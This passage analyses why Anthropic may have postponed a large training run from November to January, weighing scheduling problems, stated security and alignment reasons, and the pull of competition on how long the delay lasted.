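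Ordinary scheduling is the hardest explanation to check. Large runs can start late because chips arrive late, software fails or the data is not ready. Rojas lists Anthropic releases in September, October and November, and the company also had a new internal model in November. None of this shows that the run would have started late anyway, and Amodei presents the move from November to January as a deliberate choice. The original training plan and the computing cluster's records could settle the matter. If the data and chips were ready in November, scheduling would be a poor explanation.

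The stated reasons explain Anthropic's decision to wait better than they explain the length of the wait. Neither security nor alignment work naturally ends after six weeks, and the company's broader security goal is not due until July. Anthropic has not published a safety threshold that would explain the January date. Amodei's remarks about competitors suggest why the company might not want to wait much longer, since another six weeks could use up most of a three-month lead. Competition could therefore have limited the delay even if the two stated reasons are sincere.
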